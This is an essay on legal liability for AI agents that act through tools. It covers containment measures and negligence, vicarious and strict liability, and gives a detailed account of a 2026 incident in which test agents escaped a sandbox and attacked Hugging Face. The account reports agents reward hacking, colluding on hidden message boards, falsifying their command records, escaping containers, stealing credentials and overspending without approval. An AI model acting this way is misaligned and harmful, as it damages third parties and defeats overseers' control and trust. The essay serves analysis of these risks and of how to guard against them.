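# Liability for AI agents that act through tools: when an operator's precautions are enough

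## AI agents, the limits put on them, and three grounds of liability

An AI agent is a computer system, built on an AI model, that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. Businesses use agents to repair software, answer customers, book travel and place orders. Because an agent works on real accounts and machines, it can harm people who have never dealt with the business that runs it, for example by deleting their data, locking them out of a service or breaking into their computers. Liability law determines whether the business must pay for that harm. The answer depends largely on the limits the business put on the agent beforehand and on the legal ground the victim chooses, since good precautions can defeat claims on some grounds but not others.

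### From goal to action

Most current agents rely on a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots. By itself, such a model can only take in text and produce text. The agent acts through tools such as a command line (where typed commands control a computer), a browser, an e-mail account or a payment method. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, compares language models to copilots and agents to autopilots.

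*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes how an ordinary program connects the model to the tools. The program keeps a list of messages that begins with standing instructions and the user's request. It sends the list to the model, which returns the name of a tool and instructions for using it. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the list and sends the list back to the model. It repeats these steps until the model's output indicates that the task is done.

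A hypothetical logistics company lets an agent repair its route-planning software, which has begun to crash at night. The agent has a command line, the company's source code repository and one credential, a digital key to the company's account with a cloud provider. It runs in a container, an isolated environment on a computer, and from there it can reach only a package server, which supplies the ready-made components the company's code depends on. The agent uses the credential to sign in to that server.

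An engineer asks the agent to find out why the route planner crashes and to fix it. The agent reads the crash report, which points to an outdated component, and downloads a newer version from the package server. The new version does not work with the old code, so the agent rewrites part of the code and runs the tests. Two of them fail. Nobody at the company knew at the outset that these tests would fail, and the agent's next step depends on why they did.

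An operator cannot list an agent's actions in advance. Older software agents chose from a predefined set of actions, as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out, whereas agents built on language models select tools and revise their plans as results come in. An agent with access to a command line has a practically endless range of choices, since it can enter any command that the computer can run. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other cyber-security agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, warns that even an identical request may lead to different actions on different days. Text that the agent reads while working can also change what it does, and attackers exploit this by planting instructions in web pages or e-mails, a technique known as prompt injection.

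The request itself leaves gaps. In Kolt's example, a user tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform from a $100,000 investment, but does not say which platforms it may use, when it must ask for consent, or whether it may hand work to other agents. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, regard such gaps as unavoidable because anticipating every situation would cost far too much.

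An operator can still foresee the kinds of thing that go wrong. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* draws on incidents that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, logged internally. One agent, asked to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a code base), deleted branches on a shared server that the user may have wanted to keep. Another met a login error and, instead of asking for permission, searched the computer's settings for other keys, which might have been meant for a different task. Agents' actions have also affected strangers. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on an ABC News report about an AI assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes. The assistant removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's explicit approval and could not reverse the removal. The loss was tiny, but if the agent had cancelled a stranger's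 shipment instead, a court would have to decide who answers for a harmful step that no human ordered.

Two organisations are usually involved. The operator runs the agent and sets its tools and limits; statutes often call it the "deployer". The developer builds the AI model. The logistics company is an operator. It cannot retrain the model, but it decides what the container can reach and what the credential gives access to. Gabison and Xian also describe agent providers, which buy access to a developer's model and sell a finished agent built on it, so a third business may come between the operator and the developer. A developer that runs its own agent is also the operator, as OpenAI was in July 2026 when agents in one of its security tests broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

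### The precautions and their weak points

Instructing an agent to stay within its limits makes misconduct less likely, as does safety training, but *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) argues that neither is a guarantee, and that operators should design every other control as if an attacker had already taken over the agent. The paper proposes a design but reports no measurements of how well it performs, though others share its starting point. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), which covers comments on agent security requested by a US government centre for AI standards, found wide agreement that established security principles remain relevant but need adapting to agents.

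The first of those principles is isolation. A sandbox is a computing environment meant to keep whatever runs in it away from other systems, and a container is the common, cheap form. A container keeps the logistics company's agent away from other programs and files on the same machine, but the agent can still ruin the repository inside it. Containers also share the kernel, the core of the host computer's operating system, so *Tracekit Box* (2026) treats a kernel flaw in one container as a flaw in all of them. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and has its own kernel. This isolates the agent more strongly, though the software that creates the virtual machine can also have flaws. Configuration matters as much as the choice between the two. If an operator gives a container administrator's powers over the host, or shares the host's folders with it, the agent can affect the host without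 exploiting any flaw.

Anthropic's sandbox for its coding agent adds a second boundary around the network, according to the company's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025). This boundary matters most to outsiders, because an agent cannot damage a computer it cannot connect to. The usual method is to block every connection except those to a short list of destinations. The list does not prevent misuse of the destinations on it. For example, if the logistics company's package server can connect to the public internet, a flaw in that server may give the agent a route to destinations the company never permitted. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn that an incomplete or outdated list can let agents reach resources beyond their intended privileges.

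How much harm an agent can do once it reaches a system depends on its credentials. A narrow credential gives access only to what the task requires, and a short-lived one expires when the job ends, so a leaked key may soon be useless. Neither prevents harm within the permitted scope. For example, a key that lets the agent replace a software package also lets it replace the package with a broken one. These limits typically fail because an operator grants broad access and nobody reviews it. The six agencies' guidance describes a hypothetical company that gives a purchasing agent broad access to finance systems, e-mail and contracts and checks the permissions only on the first day. An attacker later takes over a minor tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's access to alter contracts and approve payments. Some operators keep keys out of the agent's environment and have a separate program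 use them on its behalf. Anthropic's engineers, quoted by the blogger Willison (2026), explain that a credential cannot be stolen from the sandbox if it was never there.

These measures limit what an agent can do. Operators also supervise its actions, but Anthropic concedes that any probabilistic defence will miss some cases.

Human approval is the best-known form of supervision. The agent proposes a risky action, such as deleting records or opening a new network connection, and waits until a person agrees. This can stop a mistake before it does damage, which is valuable when the action can't be undone. But the person may not review the request carefully. Users of Anthropic's coding agent accept 93% of the requests they see, and Anthropic reports that people stop paying close attention after enough clicking. The percentage alone does not prove carelessness, since most of the requests may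 have deserved approval. Still, an approval given out of habit provides no protection, and a person who sees only a technical command may not grasp its effect on a third party. Some users also wrongly set the agent to approve all commands of a certain type in advance, so dangerous ones run without review. The six agencies therefore recommend that system designers or operators, and never the agent, decide which actions need approval.

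Logging records what an agent did, and monitoring means watching those records, by eye or by software, for signs of trouble. Neither blocks an action, but both shorten the time between the first wrong step and the operator's response, and they preserve evidence for a later lawsuit. However, agents can act faster than people can read, and some tools work outside what the operator monitors. An agent with permission to change the logs can also erase its own traces. In the agencies' example, an update agent told to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs" does both because its permissions allow both. Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) report in *Airlock* that reviews of recent incidents found agents able to escape from containers and virtual machines, and that audits found some had disabled monitoring and tampered with logs. The agencies propose giving agents no write access to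 logs and comparing several independent monitoring systems.

Finally, an operator needs a way to stop the agent. A supervisor may press a button, or software may halt the agent when it exceeds a budget, repeats an action too often or meets a situation that its rules do not cover. Stopping the agent limits further harm but does not repair harm already done. The operator must also stop everything the agent has started. Some agents start sub-agents, helpers that take over parts of a task, and the operator may not see all of them. Shutting down the logistics company's container would do little if the agent had already started a process on another machine, where a long-lived credential would keep working until somebody cancelled it.

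Each measure fails in a different way, so the six agencies recommend overlapping layers to keep one flaw from exposing everything. A kernel flaw would let the logistics agent out of its container, but a separate firewall might still block its network access, and an alert might still prompt an engineer to step in. The layers help only if they do not share a weak point. A firewall rule that runs on the same machine as the container may fail with it.

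### Negligence

A person harmed by the agent will normally turn to tort law, the part of private law that lets people sue for compensation when they have no contract with the wrongdoer. Judges made most of it by deciding cases, although legislatures can change it. Its broadest ground is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused them damage.

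Duty concerns whether the defendant had to take care towards the claimant at all. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) states that in US law everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property, and that a company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. English law also protects strangers against careless physical damage. Courts in both systems are more reluctant to recognise a duty where the claimant has lost only money.

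A defendant breaches the duty by taking less care than a sensible organisation would have in the same circumstances. Courts judge this by what the defendant could have known beforehand, and they weigh the burden of a further precaution against the risk it would have reduced. The duty requires reasonable care, not perfect safety, so an escape does not by itself prove a breach.

Causation requires that the breach contributed to the loss. Suppose the logistics company carelessly dropped its rule that a person must approve deletions, and its agent then got out through a kernel flaw and crashed another firm's server by flooding it with requests. An approval rule for deletions would not have stopped the flood, so the claim cannot rest on that carelessness. Even where a breach did contribute, a court may find that the harm was unforeseeable or that a later event relieves the defendant of liability.

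Damage, the last element, means a loss that the law compensates. If the agent reaches a stranger's server but causes the stranger no such loss, a negligence claim will generally fail, no matter how poor the container was.

Precautions matter mainly when a court decides whether a company breached its duty of care. The company can win if it chose a suitable sandbox, configured it properly and reacted quickly to warnings, even though its agent escaped and an innocent firm lost its data. That firm then bears the loss unless it has insurance or can sue someone else. Even a suitable sandbox may itself be evidence of carelessness if its settings were wrong.

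Van der Merwe and colleagues imagined a related case two years before the escapes of 2026. Researchers at an AI company prompt a model to write a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. The worm exploits a weakness in the company's containment, leaves the test environment and damages property around the world. They thought it plausible that the company would be liable for failing to take reasonable precautions. This was a prediction, and they noted that courts had said little or nothing about companies that develop general-purpose models. Their example also doesn't specify whether the company could have discovered the weakness in time, which would decide a negligence case.

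An operator can face a negligence claim over how it chose an agent or how it supervised one. Gabison and Xian discuss both claims under the names that US law uses for human workers, negligent selection and negligent supervision. An operator that gave an unreliable agent a delicate job might face a claim for negligent selection, and one that ignored a week of alerts might face a claim for negligent supervision. Both claims concern the operator's own conduct, so it can defend itself with evidence that it selected and monitored the agent carefully.

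### Vicarious and strict liability

Vicarious liability makes one party pay for another's wrong. The standard case is an employer whose delivery driver carelessly hits a pedestrian at work. The employer must pay even if it checked the driver's record, paid for training and maintained the van perfectly, because the claim depends on the driver's wrong and the driver's relationship with the employer. Limits on the worker's job can still matter, because the wrong must be sufficiently connected to the work, but an employer cannot escape liability simply by having forbidden careless driving.

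If courts applied this rule to AI agents, the logistics company could not defend itself merely by showing that it had built a good sandbox. It is uncertain whether they will. An AI agent is not a legal person, so it is hard to say that it committed a wrong of its own. The law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, raises a similar difficulty. Kolt quotes the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, which defines agency as a relationship between two persons who both agree to it. Gabison and Xian accept that current AI agents cannot form a true agency relationship, but they assume that an operator may exercise enough control to trigger vicarious liability. This is a proposal for how the law could work that no settled rule yet supports.

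Strict liability does not require carelessness. Van der Merwe and colleagues give keeping wild animals and storing explosives in populated areas as US examples, where the owner pays for the resulting harm even after taking all due care. The hard part for a claimant is showing that the activity belongs in this category. Judges consider how large the risk is, how common and valuable the activity is, and how far reasonable care can reduce the danger. Precautions therefore matter only when the court classifies the activity. If good sandboxes make agents acceptably safe, that is a reason against strict liability for running them. Once a court has decided that strict liability applies, an operator cannot use the quality of its own sandbox as a defence. Van der Merwe and colleagues expected courts to be slow to add new activities to the category.

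Makers and sellers of defective products are also subject to product liability rules, which lawyers often call strict. In the United States that label is only partly accurate, because some of the rules examine the maker's choices much as negligence law does. The rules concern the supply of a product, so they fit a claim against a developer or software vendor better than one against a logistics company that uses an agent in its own workshop.

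A victim can allege in one lawsuit that the operator was negligent, that it is liable for the agent's actions as an employer is for a driver's, and that it owes compensation regardless of fault. The operator's precautions may defeat the negligence claim while the other two continue.

### Complaints, rulings and precedents

Lawsuits over AI agents are recent, and their documents differ greatly in weight. A claimant opens a case in a US court with a complaint, and in England with a claim form and particulars of claim. These documents set out allegations that the defendant may deny and nobody has yet tested. A ruling is a court's decision on a question in the case. Many rulings come early and leave the facts undecided. When a US defendant asks a judge to dismiss a complaint, the judge generally assumes that the alleged facts are true and considers only whether they would support a legal claim.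 A claimant who survives that stage may continue the case but has not yet proved that the defendant was careless.

A precedent is a ruling on a point of law that guides later cases. It binds lower courts in the same legal system, but judges elsewhere can choose whether to follow it. Each US state has its own tort law, so a tort ruling by California's highest court would not bind a court in Texas or London. Precedents also take time to emerge. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that years or even decades can pass between filing a tort claim and final judgment, and that the parties settle most viable claims before a court decides them. As of late November 2026, no known ruling had decided whether an operator with sound precautions must pay for what its agent did after an escape.

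## How agents got out of their limits in 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face's production systems, the computers that serve its users. Whether OpenAI's precautions were reasonable depends on what the sandbox allowed, which flaw the agents used and what OpenAI had already seen its agents do.

Most of the evidence comes from the two companies. Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents had attacked it, and a detailed reconstruction followed on 27 July. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. The same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside review, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both independent research organisations. They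 analysed about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent one another.

OpenAI set the scope of that review. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues put the formal start at 26 June, but nearly everything they read dated from 7 July or later. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response. The account of the warnings OpenAI missed therefore comes from OpenAI's own report, though a company that expects legal claims against it has little reason to invent such admissions.

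### The test and the sandbox

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software vulnerability into a working attack. Each agent must break into a target program through one specified vulnerability and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, to prove that it succeeded. OpenAI ran the test on its own computers. ExploitGym's maintainers had no part in operating that environment, according to the passage from Hugging Face's reconstruction quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

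About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI used only internally and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public.

To measure the models' full capabilities, OpenAI left out safeguards that its customers' agents have. It switched off the classifiers that detect and block dangerous cyber activity, and omitted its usual standing instructions and the second model that reviews risky actions before they run. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its coding product's instructions and surrounding software could reduce agents' tendency to break into systems outside the task by more than 99%. The reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked.

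OpenAI obtained these results itself, once it knew what to look for. They also don't show that every safeguard could have stayed on. The classifiers would have flagged the ExploitGym tasks themselves, so leaving the classifiers on would have defeated the test. It is less clear that an instruction to stay within bounds would have defeated it.

With those safeguards gone, containment depended on the sandbox. Each agent worked in a container with tools such as a command line, a browser and a package installer, but no direct internet connection. It got its packages from Artifactory, a JFrog product that OpenAI ran on its own machines. Like the package server in the logistics company's system, Artifactory could fetch material from outside when the agents could not. Until early July many research tasks shared one credential for it, and Artifactory did not separate different users' activity. Some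 other experiments had a second route, a web cache that let agents retrieve internet content under central controls.

### Warnings from May to July

On 8 May an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that depended on files in Google Drive, which it could not open. OpenAI had not intended the task to be impossible. The agent tried and failed to make Artifactory access the internet on its behalf. Four days later another agent that lacked a file left a note in Artifactory asking for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using Artifactory as a message board. They did not need a software flaw to do this, because the shared credential already let them write files there.

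By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, partly with information from the message board. An internal team noticed activity on the board and forbidden internet access at about that time. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated experiment found six Hugging Face user credentials exposed online. They used the credentials, through the web cache, to create a repository on Hugging Face and a small program there that relayed their traffic. OpenAI's agents were therefore using strangers' accounts on Hugging Face more than six weeks before they broke into its servers in July, though OpenAI has no evidence that the earlier activity led to the intrusion.

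In the next, more serious episode, agents in an ExploitGym run used another unknown flaw on 26 June to turn the shared credential into administrator access to Artifactory. The next day a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to the ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. It continued until the agents' traffic overwhelmed Artifactory late on 4 July, and responders did not find evidence of the takeover until 5 July.

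OpenAI took Artifactory offline the same day, built a replacement, removed the shared credential from new research tasks, blocked the vulnerable route and restricted the requests agents could make. It reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July and resumed cyber tests on 7 July.

The agents had spent weeks attacking a service that could reach the internet, yet they still had access to it. The managers responsible for incident response had not understood why the message board mattered. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) presents the same report more harshly, as evidence that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

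### From the sandbox to Hugging Face

The new ExploitGym runs started on the evening of 7 July and launched tens of thousands of agents. Just after midnight UTC, an agent opened a public website. The agents had found another flaw in Artifactory that let them send requests through it to the internet. The flaw was a zero-day, meaning that the software's maker did not know about it and no fix existed when it was first used.

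At least one of OpenAI's other barriers, its network controls, stopped an agent for a while. On 9 July the agent gained administrator control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly, but the controls blocked the connection. The agent then got out through Artifactory, which the controls allowed it to use.

The agents also rebuilt their message board, this time by writing messages as folder names. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had used the main board. They exchanged techniques, handed out assignments and, from 10 July, shared Hugging Face credentials that one agent had found in a public dataset. Early on 11 July, an agent uploaded a doctored dataset that made a Hugging Face server disclose confidential settings, including credentials for the production systems. That afternoon, an agent ran its own commands on a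 server. About 700 agents eventually took part in the attack. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one small part of the system to having administrator-level access across several clusters of linked servers.

Accounts of the attack give different starting dates because they count from different events:

- OpenAI launched the test runs on 7 July, which is where the outside review begins in practice.
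- The first agent reached the internet on 8 July.
- The earliest action that Hugging Face recovered dates from 02:28 on 9 July, and the last from 14:14 on 13 July, according to the timeline excerpted by skybrian, in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.
- A Hugging Face production server first disclosed its data on 11 July.

The recovered record spans about four and a half days, but Hugging Face counts only about two and a half days of activity inside its own infrastructure. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* adds that most of the activity fell within a single day. The record contains only the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face could reconstruct, so the true total may be higher.

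The companies and the outside reviewers also disagree about what the agents wanted. Hugging Face concluded that they wanted to steal the solutions to the test, and OpenAI describes an attempt to find or steal answers. Wijk and colleagues, who read the agents' written reasoning, found that most were looking for clues about how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. In their reasoning, they dismissed those flags as useless because they expected the scorer to check how each agent had obtained its flag. OpenAI had never installed such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had.

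On either reading, the agents were cheating on a test. Researchers call this reward hacking, and OpenAI describes it as a long-standing problem found in all current frontier language models. Impossible tasks made the problem worse. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among these. The test's creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible. But OpenAI also calls the incident an outlier caused by a rare combination of events. Both descriptions may be right, since cheating by a single agent was familiar but hundreds of agents had not been known to cooperate in an attack. A court considering foreseeability would have to decide how precisely OpenAI needed to foresee what happened.

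Some agents also learned to make their records show a different command from the one they had run, which makes events harder to reconstruct. Wijk and colleagues found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined. The cases they saw were small trials meant to deceive the scorer rather than people, but they could not rule out subtler ones. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the material. That model had taken part in the attack, and they caught it making mistakes.

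### Damage, detection and repair

The agents ran code on 41 of the workers, or processing units, behind Hugging Face's dataset service. They took production credentials, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private user data. They also changed the code in one private repository and proposed the change for adoption, but it never reached the live system. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets. It still had to rebuild compromised machines, replace credentials and bring in outside forensic specialists.

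On 9 July agents also took over a container that a customer was renting from Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base for the attack. The customer's application required no login. Modal says its own platform was not compromised. Agents also found credentials in a public archive for a user's account at a company that OpenAI calls only "Organization 1". They stored stolen credentials and attack files in that account. OpenAI has found no wider effect on the company.

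Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, when its monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security signals, flagged the attack. By 13 July the company had cut off the agents' access, and on 16 July it announced the incident. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data.

OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, eleven days after the first agent had reached the internet, and concerned a further break-out into OpenAI's internal systems. Agents used a recent, publicly known kernel flaw to escape a container and take control of the machine it ran on. In a separate run, agents of another internal model regained administrator access to Artifactory. They used keys and code that earlier agents had left in a part of its storage that anyone on the network could read without logging in. Between the alert at 12:03 and 17:37, when responders began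 stopping the runs, agents read 956 secrets, such as keys and passwords, from an internal store.

OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July. Its responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, asked Hugging Face to cancel them, and learned that the company had already replaced two of them after the intrusion. Willison (2026) reports the same sequence in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, drawing on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. OpenAI made the connection public on 21 July.

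OpenAI's first repairs removed the route the agents had used. On 20 July it blocked ExploitGym, cut Artifactory off from the research containers and required each workload to run in its own small virtual machine. It also denied all outbound connections at first. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the internal model that had driven the attack.

OpenAI later addressed the slow response by adding a second, independent layer of network controls for risky work and expanding its automated monitoring of agents' written reasoning. The most serious alerts now page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. OpenAI estimates that if this monitoring had been running in July, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. No outside reviewer has confirmed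 that estimate.

### What other operators could have known, and when

OpenAI's internal warnings count against OpenAI, but other operators never saw those alerts and could not have acted on them. For those operators, the relevant dates are the publication dates.

On 16 July, Hugging Face reported that an autonomous agent system had broken into its platform. It did not know which model was behind the attack, but suspected either a hosted model stripped of its safeguards or an open one. Its notice did not suggest that a developer's own sandbox had failed. The sandbox failure became public on 21 July, when OpenAI (2026) acknowledged its part in the incident. After that, an operator could hardly claim that no one had foreseen an agent leaving a test environment and attacking a third party.

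The companies publicly identified the weak component a week later. On 28 July, Willison (2026) noted in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that it was Artifactory, and that JFrog's release notes for a new version listed eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI. A company like the hypothetical logistics firm then had a reason to install the update if it used Artifactory, and a more general reason to check which of its permitted services could reach the internet.

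In early August, OpenAI disclosed in a Black Hat talk that agents had been using improvised message boards since May and had compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure. By the middle of the month, incidents had also been reported elsewhere. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, reports OpenAI's position that incidents involving the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and the security-testing firm Irregular were separate from the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues mention reports of similar message boards in incidents involving other companies' agents. If those reports are accurate, improvised communication between agents was not limited to OpenAI's research model.

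The public learned the full chronology from the reports of 26 August, including that the test continued after the alert of 27 June. An operator that left a similar alert unanswered in September would therefore be in a weaker position than one that did so in June.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened the state's lawsuit against OpenAI, alleges that since the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI and others have identified similar attacks by OpenAI's agents on code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases holding health information. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These allegations are untested, and the total does not show how many of those agents reached an outsider's computer.

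The table separates the documented escapes and misuse of access by cause. Detection times run from the first known event of each kind.

| Date in 2026 | What let the agents through | Time to detection | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 12 May: message board in Artifactory | Over-wide permission: a shared credential that let agents write files | About two weeks until an internal team noticed such activity | None known outside OpenAI; agents shared methods of attack |
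| By 26 May: internet access through Artifactory | Software flaw | An internal team noticed forbidden internet access at about the same time | No outside damage reported |
| 26 May: use of Hugging Face accounts through the web cache | Permitted web access combined with users' exposed credentials | OpenAI gives no date | Unauthorised repository and relay programs on Hugging Face |
| 26 June: takeover of Artifactory | Unknown software flaw combined with the shared credential | Network alert after one day; takeover discovered after nine | Artifactory outage inside OpenAI |
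| 8–13 July: escape and attack on Hugging Face | Unknown flaw in Artifactory, then exposed credentials and flaws at Hugging Face | Hugging Face: about two days after its servers were breached; OpenAI: alert after 11 days, connection made after 12 | Stolen credentials, code and private data; cost of investigation and rebuilding |
| 9 July: takeover of a Modal customer's container | Customer's application open without a login | About four days, when Hugging Face alerted Modal | Unauthorised control of the container and its use in the attack |
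| 19 July: break-out into OpenAI's internal systems | Publicly known kernel flaw; in a separate run, keys left in openly readable storage | Alert the same day; shutdown began five and a half hours later | Internal secrets read and servers compromised |

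## Whether an agent's act counts as the operator's act

No one has shown that anyone at OpenAI told its agents to break into Hugging Face. If a court still treated the break-in as OpenAI's own act, which lawyers call attribution, the company would be liable for it, whatever precautions it had taken. The usual model for attribution is an employer's liability for its staff, but software does not fit that model easily. Laws against hacking raise a further difficulty because they require knowledge or intent.

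### Why a careful employer still pays

Vicarious liability requires that a worker committed a tort and that the tort was sufficiently connected to the job. US courts ask whether the employee acted within the "scope of employment". English courts ask whether the wrongdoer was an employee, or in a position much like one, and whether the wrong was closely connected with the work the employer had authorised.

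Judges give several reasons for making even a careful employer pay. The employer profits from the work, so it should bear the losses the work regularly causes. It can insure against them and pass the cost on in its prices, while the worker often cannot pay at all. The rule also makes employers consider how much of an activity to undertake. A court deciding whether a haulage firm was careless looks at the driver's training and the brakes, but seldom asks whether the firm should have sent out fewer lorries. A firm that pays for every careless driver has to consider that too. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July, and a court hearing a negligence claim might study their sandbox at length without asking whether the company should have run so many.

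The EU has no common rule on vicarious liability, and some countries treat careful employers more leniently than others. Section 831 of the German Civil Code lets an employer avoid liability by proving that it chose and supervised the worker with proper care, though claimants can get around this defence, for example by alleging that the firm organised its business badly. French employers have no such defence. If courts extended these rules to AI agents, good precautions might defeat a claim in Germany but not in France or England.

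### Software in the law of agency

In the law of agency, an agent must be a person, such as an employee. Section 1.04 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) defines a person as an individual, an organisation, a government body or any other entity that can hold rights and owe obligations.

Comment e, an explanatory note to that section, classifies computer programs, "at present", as instrumentalities of the people who use them. If a program malfunctions, even in a way that neither its designer nor its user anticipated, the user's legal position is the same as if any other tool had failed.

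Suppose the hypothetical logistics company's agent wipes another firm's server. Because the agent is legally a tool, like a crane, the firm cannot argue that the agent committed a tort for which the company must pay. For the same reason, the company cannot shift all the blame to the agent as a separate wrongdoer. The court would ask how the company chose, configured and watched its tool, as in any negligence case.

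The *Restatement* does not bind a court unless that court adopts it. The comment also long predates programs that can plan and carry out a week's work, and its phrase "at present" leaves room for a different answer. English law has no equivalent text but should reach the same result as the comment, since vicarious liability there also depends on another person's tort.

### The argument for treating operators like employers

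Someone who wants courts to go further can argue by analogy, without claiming that software is a person. The argument needs four premises:

1. Employers pay for their employees' torts because they profit from the work, control it and can bear the loss better than the victim or the worker.
2. Operators stand in the same position towards their AI agents.
3. An AI agent can do something that would have been a tort if an employee had done it.
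4. A court can attribute that act to the operator even though the agent itself is not liable to anyone.

An English claimant cannot hold an operator vicariously liable for an AI agent's act just by showing that the reasons behind vicarious liability apply to software. In a 2023 case about a Jehovah's Witness congregation, the UK Supreme Court told judges to decide such claims by applying the two established tests. Judges may use the reasons behind the tests only as a final check in difficult cases.

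The second premise is mostly sound. An operator chooses the work, keeps the savings and can buy insurance, and its agent owns nothing. But it is doubtful that the operator has enough control over how the agent works. A customer who hires a plumber, an independent contractor, specifies the result but not the method, and is generally not liable for the plumber's torts. Yao (2026) argues in *Acting with AI* that a user who gives an AI agent a broad goal resembles the plumber's customer. In one of Yao's examples, taken from a newspaper report, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He could not pay it, and eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao would look first to the developer or deployer for liability, because they let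 the agent negotiate without a spending cap or a request for confirmation.

This comparison is a better defense for a consumer with a finished product than for the logistics company. The company picks the tools, issues the credential, decides which steps need approval and can stop the work at any time. That is close to the control that makes someone an employer. Someone harmed by a plumber can also sue the plumber, who probably carries insurance, but nobody can sue an AI agent.

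In negligence, the law has long measured care by conduct. This weakens the critics' objection to the third premise, which is that software has no mind and so cannot be careless or malicious, leaving no wrong for the operator to answer for. In *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), a man built a hayrick badly, and it caught fire and destroyed a neighbour's cottages. He pleaded that he had followed his own best judgement, but the court held him to the standard of a person of ordinary prudence. A judge could likewise ask whether a competent engineer with the same information would have run the command that the AI agent ran.

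In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin accept that current AI systems lack intentions in the human sense. They argue that the law can still apply objective standards, by requiring reasonable conduct from the people and companies behind these systems or by presuming that a system intends the foreseeable consequences of what it does. In their view, nobody should get a lighter duty of care by replacing a human worker with a program.

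If a company must pay when its engineer carelessly deletes a stranger's files, it should probably also pay when its software does the same. But a court could accept this and still not hold the company vicariously liable. Ayres and Balkin focus largely on what the humans behind AI systems must do to reduce risk, and an operator that had done all of it could argue that it had met its duty.

Even full vicarious liability would not make the operator pay for every accident, because the agent's conduct would still have to fall below the standard of care. Suppose the logistics company's agent installs an official update, and code that a criminal hid in it damages another firm's server. If no reasonable check would have revealed the code, a careful engineer would have installed the update too. The agent would have committed no wrong that could be attributed to the company, so the company would owe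 nothing on this ground.

The fourth premise departs furthest from existing law. English judges have extended vicarious liability well beyond ordinary employment. In *Cox v Ministry of Justice* (2016), the Supreme Court held the ministry liable when a prisoner working in a prison kitchen, who had no employment contract, carelessly dropped a sack on the catering manager. But the prisoner was a person who had committed a tort, and the law does not recognise software as able to commit one. Holding an operator vicariously liable for software would therefore look like a new kind of strict liability for a machine, and a trial judge would probably leave that step to an appeal court or a legislature.

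### Whether an escape falls outside the job

If a court accepted the analogy, the operator would next argue that an agent that breaks out of its sandbox has stopped doing its job. Employers have made similar arguments in court for nearly two centuries.

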